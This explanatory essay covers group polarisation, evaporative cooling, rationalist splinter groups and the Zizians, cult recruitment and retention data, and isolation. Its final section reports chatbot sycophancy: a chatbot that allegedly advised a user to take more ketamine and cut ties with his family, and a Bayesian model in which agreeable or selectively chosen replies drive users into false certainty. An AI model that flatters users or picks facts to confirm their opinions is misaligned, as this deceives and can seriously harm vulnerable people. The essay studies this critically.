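James Stoner found the effect around 1961, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He gave management students twelve dilemmas, such as whether a man with a secure job for life should leave it for a new company that might fail. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered alone again. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that twelve of the thirteen groups gave riskier advice than their typical member had given. In their private answers afterwards,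 39% of the students had moved towards risk, 16% towards caution, and 45% had not moved. Later researchers found that groups grew more cautious on some other dilemmas, such as whether to marry. Whether a group moved towards risk or caution depended on which way its members already leaned.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported the same pattern in political attitudes. French students gave their opinions of President Charles de Gaulle and of Americans before and after discussing them in small groups. According to Brauer's (1995) summary, the students began with a good opinion of de Gaulle and a poor one of Americans, and discussion made the first better and the second worse.

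For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They screened out people whose politics were unusual for their city. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members privately rated each policy before and after the discussion, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Average support for the treaty fell from 5.13 to 2.97 in Colorado Springs and rose from 9.19 to 9.44 in Boulder, where it was already near the top of the scale. Support for affirmative action fell from 2.84 to 1.61 in Colorado Springs and rose from 5.81 to 6.38 in Boulder. Views within each group also became more similar.

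These are large shifts for such short conversations. But people gave their second ratings soon after talking, and they rated policies rather than values. Someone in Colorado Springs could have decided that the treaty wouldn't work while still caring about the climate as much as before.

Discussion does not always polarise a group. The political scientist James Fishkin brings together a varied sample of citizens and gives them briefing material with arguments on both sides. Sunstein notes that Fishkin's groups do not polarise in any regular way. At one event, according to Colorado Politics (2026), the share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. The participants had heard evidence that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

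### Arguments and comparisons

One explanation of polarisation is that like-minded people have a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose five members of a commune are wondering whether to give up private savings. Each has thought of two reasons to do it that nobody else has, and all five have thought of the same objection. After they talk, each knows ten reasons for and one against, and it seems sensible to be more confident. But five people who leaned the other way could have come up with ten objections, and the members go wrong only if they forget that nobody in the room was looking for those.

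The other explanation is that people compare themselves with others. A member who gives away 20% of her income may think she is generous until she learns that her friends give 25%. If she wants to be a little more generous than average, she might raise her share to 30%, and then her friends may feel they are falling behind.

Both explanations have support. Sunstein cites evidence that people shift about half as much when they only learn one another's positions as when they discuss them. This fits the comparison explanation, although he points out that a friend's position is also a kind of evidence. In other experiments, groups with three people from each side of an issue moved towards the middle. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment. This fits the argument explanation, because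 most people have already heard the arguments about capital punishment.

A group can also end up with a more extreme position than any member held at the start. In a study of mock juries that Sunstein ran with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, juries often awarded punitive damages as high as the highest figure any juror had favoured beforehand, or higher. Awards rose even when jurors had started with low figures. Most law students the researchers asked said it was easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. In a group devoted to a cause, members who ask for more sacrifice may have the same advantage, since anyone who argues for less can sound half-hearted.

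Sunstein concludes that people can arrive at factual or moral mistakes by "entirely rational processes". He also suggests that a group that meets every month could move a little further each time, until its members hold views they would all have rejected at the beginning. In 1999 he called this a thought experiment because he knew of no study that had tested it. He also could not find a good explanation for why most groups evidently stop polarising.

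### A model of averaging

Simple arithmetic shows how much a few outside friends might matter. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of other people's opinions and her own. Suppose the members of a group start at 0 on some scale, and their leader is at 10 and never moves. In each round, members give 20% of the weight to the leader and the rest to one another. If x is the members' current position, their next position is

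0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × x.

Each round moves them a fifth of the remaining distance to 10, so after t rounds they are at 10 × (1 − 0.8^t), which is about 8.9 after ten rounds.

If they also give 20% of the weight to outside friends who stay at 0, their next position is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × x, and they settle at 5.

| Round | No outside friends | Outside friends with 20% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
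| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

After one round the two groups look the same. In the long run, the members' position depends on the leader's share of the combined weight of the leader and friends. Friends with only 5% of the weight would hold the members at 8. If members who had settled at 5 cut off their friends and gave the friends' weight to one another, they would reach about 9.5 after ten more rounds.

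The model leaves out a lot. The weights never change, whereas a real leader would teach members to give their friends less weight. The leader's views are also fixed, though real leaders often respond to their followers' enthusiasm, and nobody joins or leaves. Because members only average the views they hear, they can never go beyond the most extreme person they listen to. The model can therefore show how a group comes to share its leader's values, but not how it arrives at values that nobody held at the start, which takes new arguments or members trying to outdo one another.

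### When the moderates leave

Just as heavy demands can screen out a commune's less committed members, a group's new direction can drive out its moderates. Their departure can also change the people who stay. In a group of ten members whose commitment runs from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. If the three least committed leave, the average rises to 7, and the member at 4 is now the least committed. If she gives weight to the people around her, she will start to become more committed too.

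When sceptics leave a group, the believers who remain hear fewer objections. Sunstein mentioned this effect in 1999, and the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He took the name from a method physicists use to chill a cloud of atoms. The fastest atoms escape from a trap and take more than their share of the energy with them, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. In his analogy, the sceptics are the atoms that escape.

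Yudkowsky relied partly on *When Prophecy Fails* to explain why cults become more fanatical after a shock. Kelly has since refuted important parts of the book's account of Dorothy Martin's group. Yudkowsky's other examples are informal. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with him, and the organisation that stayed loyal to her reportedly became more rigid. On a mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. His claim about what usually follows a shock is weaker without the prophecy case, but a group's average view still shifts when members on one side leave.

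Yudkowsky recommended tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified. If a group expels its oddest member, someone else becomes the oddest. He also suggested that one person who disagrees with everything makes milder objections easier to voice. Asch found much the same with a dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority. Yudkowsky admitted that this approach may not have worked well for him.

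### Groups that prized argument

The rationalist community values evidence and open debate, yet it has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The community formed around a series of blog posts by Yudkowsky about how to think more clearly, and many of its members worry that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) interviewed ten people connected with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, and so had unusual access but little distance from the subject.

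Of these groups, Leverage Research may be the best example of people reasoning their way to beliefs none of them had planned to adopt. It began with a theory of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Its researchers questioned one another about their own minds in sessions that could last many hours. They began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. Many of them came to believe that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. They had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even to divide up the grocery shopping, and rival factions fought with occult rituals. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame.

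A long argument can make a group too sure of its conclusion even if every step looks sound. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A group that talks every day may settle each step and treat it as certain before going on to the next. By the tenth step, its members may feel about 90% sure of the conclusion, though the argument justifies only about 35% confidence. Brennan advises believing a conclusion less when it rests on long, abstract reasoning, especially if it permits hurting people. Rationalists, however, admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief.

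They also do not always reason for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, members deferred to its leader, Brent Dill, on a shared philosophy that drew on a role-playing game. According to Brennan, when a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would consult several other followers. If three of them thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent that one to talk to the objector, who would hear a sincere argument from a friend and never learn that most of the followers he had consulted agreed with her.

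Dill also persuaded some members that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to help him was therefore worthwhile. A member who accepts that the stakes are enormous can justify nearly any sacrifice, just as the nurse could justify staying for a small chance of salvation. The member may still want to do the most good but treat the people around her in ways she would once have thought wrong.

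### The Zizians

The most notorious of these groups, the Zizians, takes its name from Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. In January 2026, the Associated Press article *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* described the Zizians as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence. Authorities call LaSota the apparent leader and link the group to six deaths between 2022 and January 2025, including those of two associates.

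The court cases are separate. LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank faced a joint trial in Maryland on trespassing, weapons and drug charges. LaSota will also represent herself in a federal gun prosecution there, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). Neither case is about the killings. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with killing her parents in 2022, according to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026). Teresa Youngblut could be sentenced to death over the shooting of a border patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Her case had no hearing date as of July 2026, according to *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). In California, Maximilian Snyder is accused of murdering Curtis Lind, a landlord who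 was the main witness against several members in an earlier case.

These are all accusations. A year after the agent's death, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. The number of deaths linked to the group therefore includes deaths for which no court has convicted a member of murder.

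Brennan treats it as fact that Zizians stabbed their landlord with a sword and had a shootout with police, and attributes both to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. On this version, a person should always escalate when threatened. This policy can deter people, since nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to fight back, but only if they know about it and can change their plans because of it. A police officer who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so it can't deter him, and if the driver escalates, both of them may die.

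Brennan also says that anything written about the group's inner life is speculative, because it has no former members to interview. This caution is hard to reconcile with certainty about why its members acted. They argued for the theory for years before the violence, which is evidence that they believed it, but not proof that a particular person acted on it on a particular day. Fear or anger might also have been enough.

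### Reasoning, isolation or distress

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the trouble and that isolation made it worse. They may be right, but people who prize argument are likely to remember arguments as the reason for what they did. Many thousands of people have read the same blog posts and worry about the same dangers without joining such a group, so the community's broad ideas are not enough to cause the trouble on their own. The stranger conclusions could matter more, but hardly anyone outside the groups held them, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of living in the group.

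Many members were also mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay rent. Transgender people were especially likely to be members. Brennan points out that their families often cut them off and that a group could feel like a refuge. People in this position have more reason to join and more to lose by leaving. But members who were distressed and believed the stakes were high did not always end up worse off. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he believed that the future depended on his work. He learned to program, became less depressed, and now has an ordinary career, perhaps because his housemates helped him become more independent.

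At Leverage, researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for food, housing and therapy. Teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal, while teams that spent their days examining one another's minds did worse. A cryptocurrency can fail in ways its makers can't deny, but a theory about a colleague's hidden motives may never be clearly tested. The teams also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not object to what the others were doing. However, Leverage did not assign people to teams at random, and the more troubled researchers may have preferred the work on psychology.

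Isolation from friends and from results probably explains how far these groups went better than the quality of their members' reasoning does. The reasoning better explains the direction they took, since lonely and unhappy people living together could have quarrelled about many things, and a particular theory led them to quarrel about demons. Brennan says Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so his case might eventually show what argument can do by itself. But no court had judged the accusation against him when Brennan wrote, and he could have been isolated without living in a group.

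All of this rests on ten interviews about groups that people noticed because they went wrong. Brennan's essay therefore cannot rule out one interviewee's suggestion that rationalist groups are no more troubled than others and are just more interesting to read about.

### Reformers

Abolitionists also argued themselves out of their society's values, often in small, fervent groups. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He entered for the prize, which he won, but while riding to London afterwards he kept thinking that if his essay was true, somebody ought to put an end to slavery. If polarisation and long chains of argument are reasons to distrust a conclusion, they seem to be reasons to distrust Clarkson's too.

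Arguments made inside a closed group do count a little, because the group may be right and an open society can be wrong for centuries. The same process can spread good causes and bad ones. Sunstein lists both the antislavery movement and the rise of Nazism as examples of social cascades, in which people adopt a view partly because others seem to hold it. He also concedes that nobody can say which views a discussion should include without already making some judgment about the issue.

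Unlike the groups in Brennan's essay, Clarkson looked for outside evidence after reaching his conclusion. He questioned sailors from slave ships in Bristol and Liverpool, and collected handcuffs and thumbscrews to show to people who disagreed with him. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of what had happened to them. This evidence did not depend on abolitionist beliefs, and opponents could challenge it in Parliament. In the United States, slavery's defenders were often the ones who shut out argument. Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery.

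Some abolitionists did reason in near isolation. In 1859 John Brown planned to seize the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, and start an uprising of slaves. He told Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and hated it as much as he did. Douglass said the plan would fail and Brown would be walking into a trap. Brown went ahead with about twenty followers, and soldiers captured him within two days. Douglass could see what was wrong with the plan without rejecting Brown's values, but he was outside the group that had spent the summer with Brown in a rented farmhouse, waiting to carry it out.

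## How many people are changed, and how lasting the change is

John Brown's raid, Jonestown and Heaven's Gate are well known because people died. A researcher who works backwards from such cases will find followers whom a group seems to have changed completely, but won't learn how many others encountered the same group and left. To find that out, the researcher has to start with everyone who encounters the group.

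### From the workshop to membership

Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them never joined. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's 1984 review of her book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week, while other writers give 8%. About 4% of the workshop guests were full-time members two years later.

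The psychologist Michael Langone, a prominent critic of such groups, considers 4% a lot because these people became full-time missionaries after a very short introduction. Critics have compared the workshops with the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, where about 1% of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ and then went back to their ordinary jobs.

The comparison does show that the church asked for much more than Graham did. But Graham's percentage covers everyone who came to hear him, while Barker's leaves out the people approached in the street who never attended a workshop. If one in twenty of those approached had agreed to attend, 4% of the guests would be only 0.2% of the people the church tried to recruit. The 4% had also spent two years in the church when they were counted, so the workshop can't account for all of the change in them.

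A workshop could still affect someone who had no intention of joining. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes three days she spent under an assumed identity at a Moonie camp in northern California. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but she was struck by how strongly the members' subtler methods influenced her. Her account is one person's impression, and she went home afterwards.

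Few groups of this kind grew large. In *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker estimated that the Unification Church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s. Richardson reports in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that more than 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that time. That is about 5% of the number who joined, and the share of joiners who stayed was probably lower, since some of the 3,000 may have grown up in the group.

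### Selection or change

We can't tell from these counts whether a group changed anyone. If 40 of every 1,000 workshop guests had always wanted to give their lives to a religious cause, and the church merely offered them one, it would have 40 members after two years. It would also have about 40 if no guest had ever wanted this but the church had a 4% chance of making each of them want it. Both explanations could fit any other percentage too.

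Randomly turning away some workshop applicants would show whether the church changes people's values or attracts people who already hold them. Suppose 2,000 people apply, and the organisers invite 1,000 at random and refuse the rest. Two years later, researchers ask all 2,000 what matters most to them, using questions that don't mention the church, such as whether they would leave their family for a cause. If 40 people in each group say they would, the church has only attracted people who already felt that way. If 40 of the invited people say so and none of the others do, the church produced the change. If the counts are 40 and 25, the church added about 15, or more if the workshop also put some guests off such causes. The researchers would need answers from all the guests, including the 960 who did not stay, because the 40 who stayed may have differed from the rest before the workshop.

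Nobody has run this experiment on a high-control group. Barker came closer than most researchers, because she also questioned people who had not joined. Field, in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists Barker's samples as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. Barker also had a comparison group from outside the church. According to Sexton, British members had more in common with that group than with American or European members. Barker asked people what their ideal in life had been when the church approached them. The answer that best distinguished members from the others was that they had wanted "something" but didn't know what.

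This suggests some selection, since members remember looking for a purpose before they found the church. But they recalled this after joining. Barker noted that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time, and a convert may well remember his old life as emptier than it was.

In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests through a 21-day series of workshops, testing them before they had decided whether to join. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. Those who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. In the end, 9% joined. They accepted no more of the creed and felt no closer to the group than the people who had dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

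Galanter's result agrees with Lofland and Stark's account of conversion, and it suggests that agreeing with a group is not enough to make someone join. The late dropouts also agreed, but friends and family seem to have drawn them back. However, Galanter was comparing only about nine people who joined (9% of 104) with about twenty-one late dropouts, so one or two unusual recruits could have made much of the difference.

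Researchers who study only members can attribute joining to almost anything. Barker mentions a study that gave causes including the search for a family, a spiritual quest, a need for security, adolescent rebellion, a taste for adventure, idealism and dead-end jobs. She remarks that anyone who reads enough of this literature might wonder why not every young adult is a member.

### Keeping members

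Barker's figures are mostly about recruitment, while Zablocki's theory is about what happens afterwards. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he quoted the sociologist Stephen Kent's view that brainwashing is a technique for retaining members rather than obtaining them. In the later version of his theory, Zablocki offered no hypothesis about recruitment. He assumed that a charismatic leader can always find willing seekers, and tried to explain how a few of them become "deployable agents", who keep obeying when nobody is watching.

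If Zablocki is right, Barker's 90% is irrelevant. Her finding that most recruits left within two years is a bigger problem for his view. He replied that turnover is a poor measure, because many organisations lose most of their newcomers and still have a stable, devoted core. That is true, but a stable core can form in two ways.

Suppose 100 people join and 40 remain after two years. If every member has the same chance of leaving in any year, about 63% stay each year (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4), and only about one would be left after ten years. If 30 are still there instead, it may be that 30 recruits were devoted from the start and the others were always going to leave, but the membership numbers would be the same if all 100 began alike and the group tightened its hold on whoever happened to stay.

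Zablocki proposed measuring each member's exit costs before and after the supposed brainwashing. In principle, he said, an exit cost is the size of the bribe it would take to get someone to leave. This would be an improvement on counting people, but the bribe measures more than the cost of leaving. With the custody fight counted in, the nurse valued staying at 60 and leaving at 45, so she would need a bribe of more than 15 to go. A contented member who valued life inside at 115 and life outside at 100, and who would lose nothing in the process of leaving, would need the same bribe. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to ask each of them why they wanted the money.

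Another of his predictions is easier to test. He said brainwashed members should keep complying for at least a while after the pressure stops, so that the group can watch them less. If members obey only while the programme is under way, the theory is wrong for that group. The two former followers of Applewhite who killed themselves after leaving Heaven's Gate fit the theory, but many others who left did not kill themselves.

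### The prisoners who stayed behind

At the end of the Korean War, prisoners could choose whether to go home. According to the Korean War Educator, a history website, 7,140 Americans were captured, of whom 4,418 returned and 21 refused. Most of the others had died. About one in 200 survivors therefore chose the other side, after up to three years in its camps.

That figure is very low for a method that many Americans feared could take over anyone's mind. It may also understate what the method could do, because Chinese records suggest that camp officials largely gave up trying to convert the Americans after the middle of 1951. Going home also doesn't prove that a man's views were unchanged. Schein and colleagues describe how the Army interviewed the returning men and gave them psychological tests in Tokyo, in Inchon and on the ships home. Intelligence officers did some of the questioning,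 and a soldier who had come to admire Communism had good reason not to tell them.

The 21 who refused repatriation had not necessarily been converted either. Clarence Adams, a black corporal from Memphis, said he stayed because of racial discrimination in the United States. He also had reason to fear going home, because he had lectured other prisoners on Communism and the Army would probably have prosecuted him. Twenty-three Americans had refused at first, according to the Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice*, and courts martial sent the two who changed their minds to prison.

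Many more prisoners on the other side refused to go home. According to *The Hijacked War*, about two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan. If refusals measured brainwashing, the United Nations camps would have been far more effective at it than the Chinese ones. The Lieber Institute's article mentions reports of elaborate psychological campaigns to turn prisoners against returning, but also says that the Communists had forced soldiers loyal to the Nationalists into their army. For those men, going to Taiwan meant rejoining their original side.

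Most of the 21 Americans eventually left China, three of them as early as July 1955. Aaron Wilson had stayed after three years of indoctrination, partly because he lacked schooling. He went back to Louisiana in 1956 and later flew an American flag in his front yard. Richard Gordon returned in 1958 and reportedly went on supporting Communism. James Veneris remained in China, put up posters during the Cultural Revolution and died there in 2004. Adams made broadcasts to black American soldiers during the Vietnam War, telling them to go home and fight for equality, and returned to Memphis in 1966. His loyalties had changed, but his anger at segregation came from his life in America.

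### What former members report

Former members' accounts of what a group did to them depend heavily on how they left. Barker's review cites several studies in which people who had left on their own were considerably less hostile than those who had been deprogrammed. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three new religions voluntarily. About two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

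Langone (2005) compares a survey that Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague published in 1986 with one that Langone published in 1992. The two surveys reached very different people. Both used snowball sampling, in which each participant helps the researchers find others.

| | Conway and colleagues | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | about 300 |
| Number of groups | 48 | 101 |
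| Deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| From the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The first survey drew on people close to the parents' organisations, which explains why so many had been deprogrammed. In the second survey, 60% of respondents had left without any intervention and the groups had expelled another 9%.

Differences like these can produce opposite findings from the same facts. Suppose that in both surveys, 80% of deprogrammed members and 20% of other former members say they were brainwashed. With the first mix, 62% of all respondents would say so (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). With the second, 28% would. A reader might conclude that groups had become gentler between the surveys, when only the sample had changed.

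The first kind of sample also shaped what critics of these groups believed. Langone recalls that so many of the parents involved had children who had gone through Boonville that "cult" made people think of Moonies. Boonville's methods were unusually systematic, and some English Moonies reportedly considered their American counterparts fanatics. He thinks critics' views became more varied in the late 1980s mainly because they began to meet older people who had walked out of many different groups.

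Neither survey reached people who had moved on from a brief membership and lost touch with everyone involved. Both also missed people whose deprogramming had failed. Barker notes that many people whose parents had them kidnapped went back to their movements more fanatical than before, so they would not appear in any survey of former members.

Surveys of current members have the opposite bias. Langone suggests in *Research on Destructive Cults* that Unification Church members with bad experiences may not have returned a mailed questionnaire. In another study, many members cooperated because the researchers had said they would be willing to present their findings in court. Richardson claims that membership is often good for people. He cites research in which members reported less distress and gave up illegal drugs, and a study in which Unification Church members felt they got more from their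 religion than matched Presbyterians and Catholics did. Some of that benefit is probably real, particularly for people who were lonely or addicted when they joined. But people whom the group had made miserable were more likely to have left before they could be surveyed.

### Harm after leaving

More recent research measures particular kinds of treatment instead of classifying groups as cults. This is more useful because a congregation can be harsh even if its church is respectable. In 2017 the psychologist Omar Saldaña and colleagues in Spain published a questionnaire on psychological abuse in groups, including isolation from family, control over daily life and humiliation. Former members who report more abuse on such questionnaires also tend to report more distress. But the same person reports both, and someone who is depressed now may remember the group as worse than it seemed at the time.

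Leaving can itself be harmful, because former members then have to cope with what they have lost. In Langone's survey, 38% of those who were students when they joined had dropped out. Such losses can distress someone whose mind the group never altered.

James Lewis and David Bromley reported in 1987 that former members who had been deprogrammed had more psychological symptoms than those who had not. They argued that critics had blamed the groups for damage that deprogramming had done. Part of the difference could also have existed before deprogramming, because parents would have been most likely to hire a deprogrammer for a son or daughter who already seemed unwell.

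### What fades and what lasts

Obedience seems to fade fastest. Most of the American soldiers who had collaborated in Korea stopped when they left the camps, as one would expect if they had done it for food, safety or an easier life. Conviction can take longer to fade. When Lifton revisited some of the Western civilians a few years after their release from Chinese prisons, most had moved away from the political views they held on release, though their fear and guilt had been slower to fade. They no longer lived in the setting that had supported those views. Jane Darrow, who had a friend in Canada who shared her views, kept more of them.

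The Bennington graduates followed the same pattern, with husbands and friends in place of fellow prisoners. A new conviction can evidently last for decades if the people around someone later in life approve of it. Nobody has shown how long it would last among people who all thought it absurd. The Heaven's Gate followers who died after leaving are the closest case, but they had spent many years in the group, and the deaths of people they loved may have influenced them more than any doctrine.

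Time in the group probably matters a lot, but the best figures are for people who stayed only briefly. A recruit who leaves after three months still has her old friends, her old habits and a clear memory of what she used to care about, all of which she may have lost after twenty years. Barker's cohort includes few people who stayed that long, and Langone's sample, whose members stayed nearly seven years on average, has no comparison group.

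People born into a group have no earlier adult life to go back to, and the group gave them their first values. Even so, Barker found that a large majority of the first generation to grow up in the Unification Church had left it. But Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports, from interviews, that people raised in such groups found it much harder to leave and build a new life than those who had joined as adults. Many had put off leaving because it would mean breaking with their parents.

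## Reasoning alone: people and brain-like AGI

Solitary confinement helps to separate the effects of missing outside correction from those of persuasion. Members of a high-control group lack outside correction because nearly everyone around them agrees with the leader, and they are also under pressure to adopt the leader's views. A prisoner in solitary confinement lacks correction because he has almost no company, but nobody in the cell is trying to convert him.

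### People alone

The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian interviewed 14 men in solitary confinement in a Massachusetts prison and published his findings in 1983. Many had panic attacks or found ordinary noises unbearable, and about a third heard voices. The men were suing the prison over their conditions, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. A larger study in Colorado followed about 250 prisoners for a year and reported in 2010 that those in solitary had not deteriorated more, on average, than the others. Critics objected that it relied on questionnaires, which prisoners might not have answered honestly. Prisoners in solitary also lose daylight, exercise and control over their day, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from the lack of conversation. Neither study examined whether the men's values had changed.

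In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie in a small room for as long as they could stand it, wearing goggles that let in only blurred light. Most gave up within a few days. Some listened to recordings that argued for telepathy and ghosts, and their belief in such things grew more than that of students who heard the same recordings in ordinary conditions. Isolation seems to have made them more receptive, perhaps because they had nothing else interesting to listen to, but the message still came from the experimenters.

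People can also develop strange beliefs in isolation without anyone suggesting them. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* repeats a 1959 account of young men in the US Air Force who stood guard alone overnight. By morning, some were confused and suspicious and believed they had heard voices. This evidence is anecdotal, and the men had presumably missed a night's sleep.

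In 2007 the psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman proposed an explanation he called social deafferentation. Deafferentation is the loss of incoming nerve signals, and *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* compares Hoffman's idea to the phantom limb that some people feel after an amputation. On this view, the parts of the brain used for dealing with other people change when a person is isolated. They start to produce social meaning where there is none, so the person hears traffic noise or their own inner speech as a voice.

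Other findings fit this. *Kafka, paranoic doubles and the brain* cites research in which lonely people were more likely to attribute human traits to machines, pets or God, and reports that isolated mountaineers, sailors and castaways sometimes sense someone beside them. *Schizophrenia and Depression Co-Morbidity* reports that rats isolated after weaning have some of the same abnormalities as people with schizophrenia. But people in the early stages of schizophrenia often withdraw from others, so their isolation may result from the illness. *Social cognition and social motivation in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* also points out that isolation is common in the general population, while psychosis is rare. Hoffman limited his claim to vulnerable people, which makes it more plausible but also harder to test.

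The research on isolation gives good reason to think that some people form false beliefs when they are alone, but very little reason to think that their values change. A prisoner who hallucinates his daughter's voice, for example, may love her as much as ever.

### A chatbot that agrees

A person who talks all day can also be reasoning nearly alone, if the other party mostly repeats his own opinions back to him. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using an AI chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) and note that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 like it. Serious cases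 had been linked to at least 14 deaths by late 2025. We can't tell from these counts how common such delusions are, or how many of these people would have developed them anyway.

One suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users often give higher ratings to answers they find agreeable. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

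In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and at first thinks each equally likely. In every round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. It replies either impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make that up. She then updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

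At first the user assumes every reply is impartial, so each item multiplies the odds of the opinion it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One item takes her from 50% to 60%, and three for the same opinion take her to 77%. Once she has heard twelve more items for an opinion than against it, she is over 99% sure. As she becomes more confident of the false opinion, she voices it more often and so hears more support for it.

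Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false opinion. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time when every reply was sycophantic, because the replies no longer depended on the truth. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies misled the user significantly more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled the user, but less often.

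Making the chatbot tell the truth helped but didn't solve the problem, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to report. In the model, only 40% of an impartial chatbot's replies support the false opinion, so the user tends to learn the truth. A sycophantic chatbot can choose between two pieces of real evidence, and the chance that at least one supports the false opinion is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. As long as the user keeps voicing that opinion, most of the true facts she hears will therefore support it.

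The other remedy was to warn the user. In this version, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was, which made her much harder to mislead. When 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still reached false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the rate fell because the sycophancy became easy to detect. Selected facts misled her more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

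The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title needs some qualification, because the user who goes wrong most often is reasoning perfectly from a false premise, that all the replies are impartial. The warned user's premise is true. If the levels of sycophancy she considers possible match the real ones, a standard theorem limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false opinion to at most 1 in 99, averaged over those levels. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a million people out of a billion users. Real users may also do worse than she does. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on anyway.

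The model concerns a factual belief rather than a value, and it assumes the user never consults anyone else. Talking to a sister, for example, would give her evidence that didn't depend on what she had just told the chatbot. But the model shows how someone could become certain of a falsehood in a closed information environment that nobody designed to deceive her. The chatbot does not aim to convince her that vaccines are dangerous, and would have supported the opposite opinion just as readily.

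### An illustration of drift

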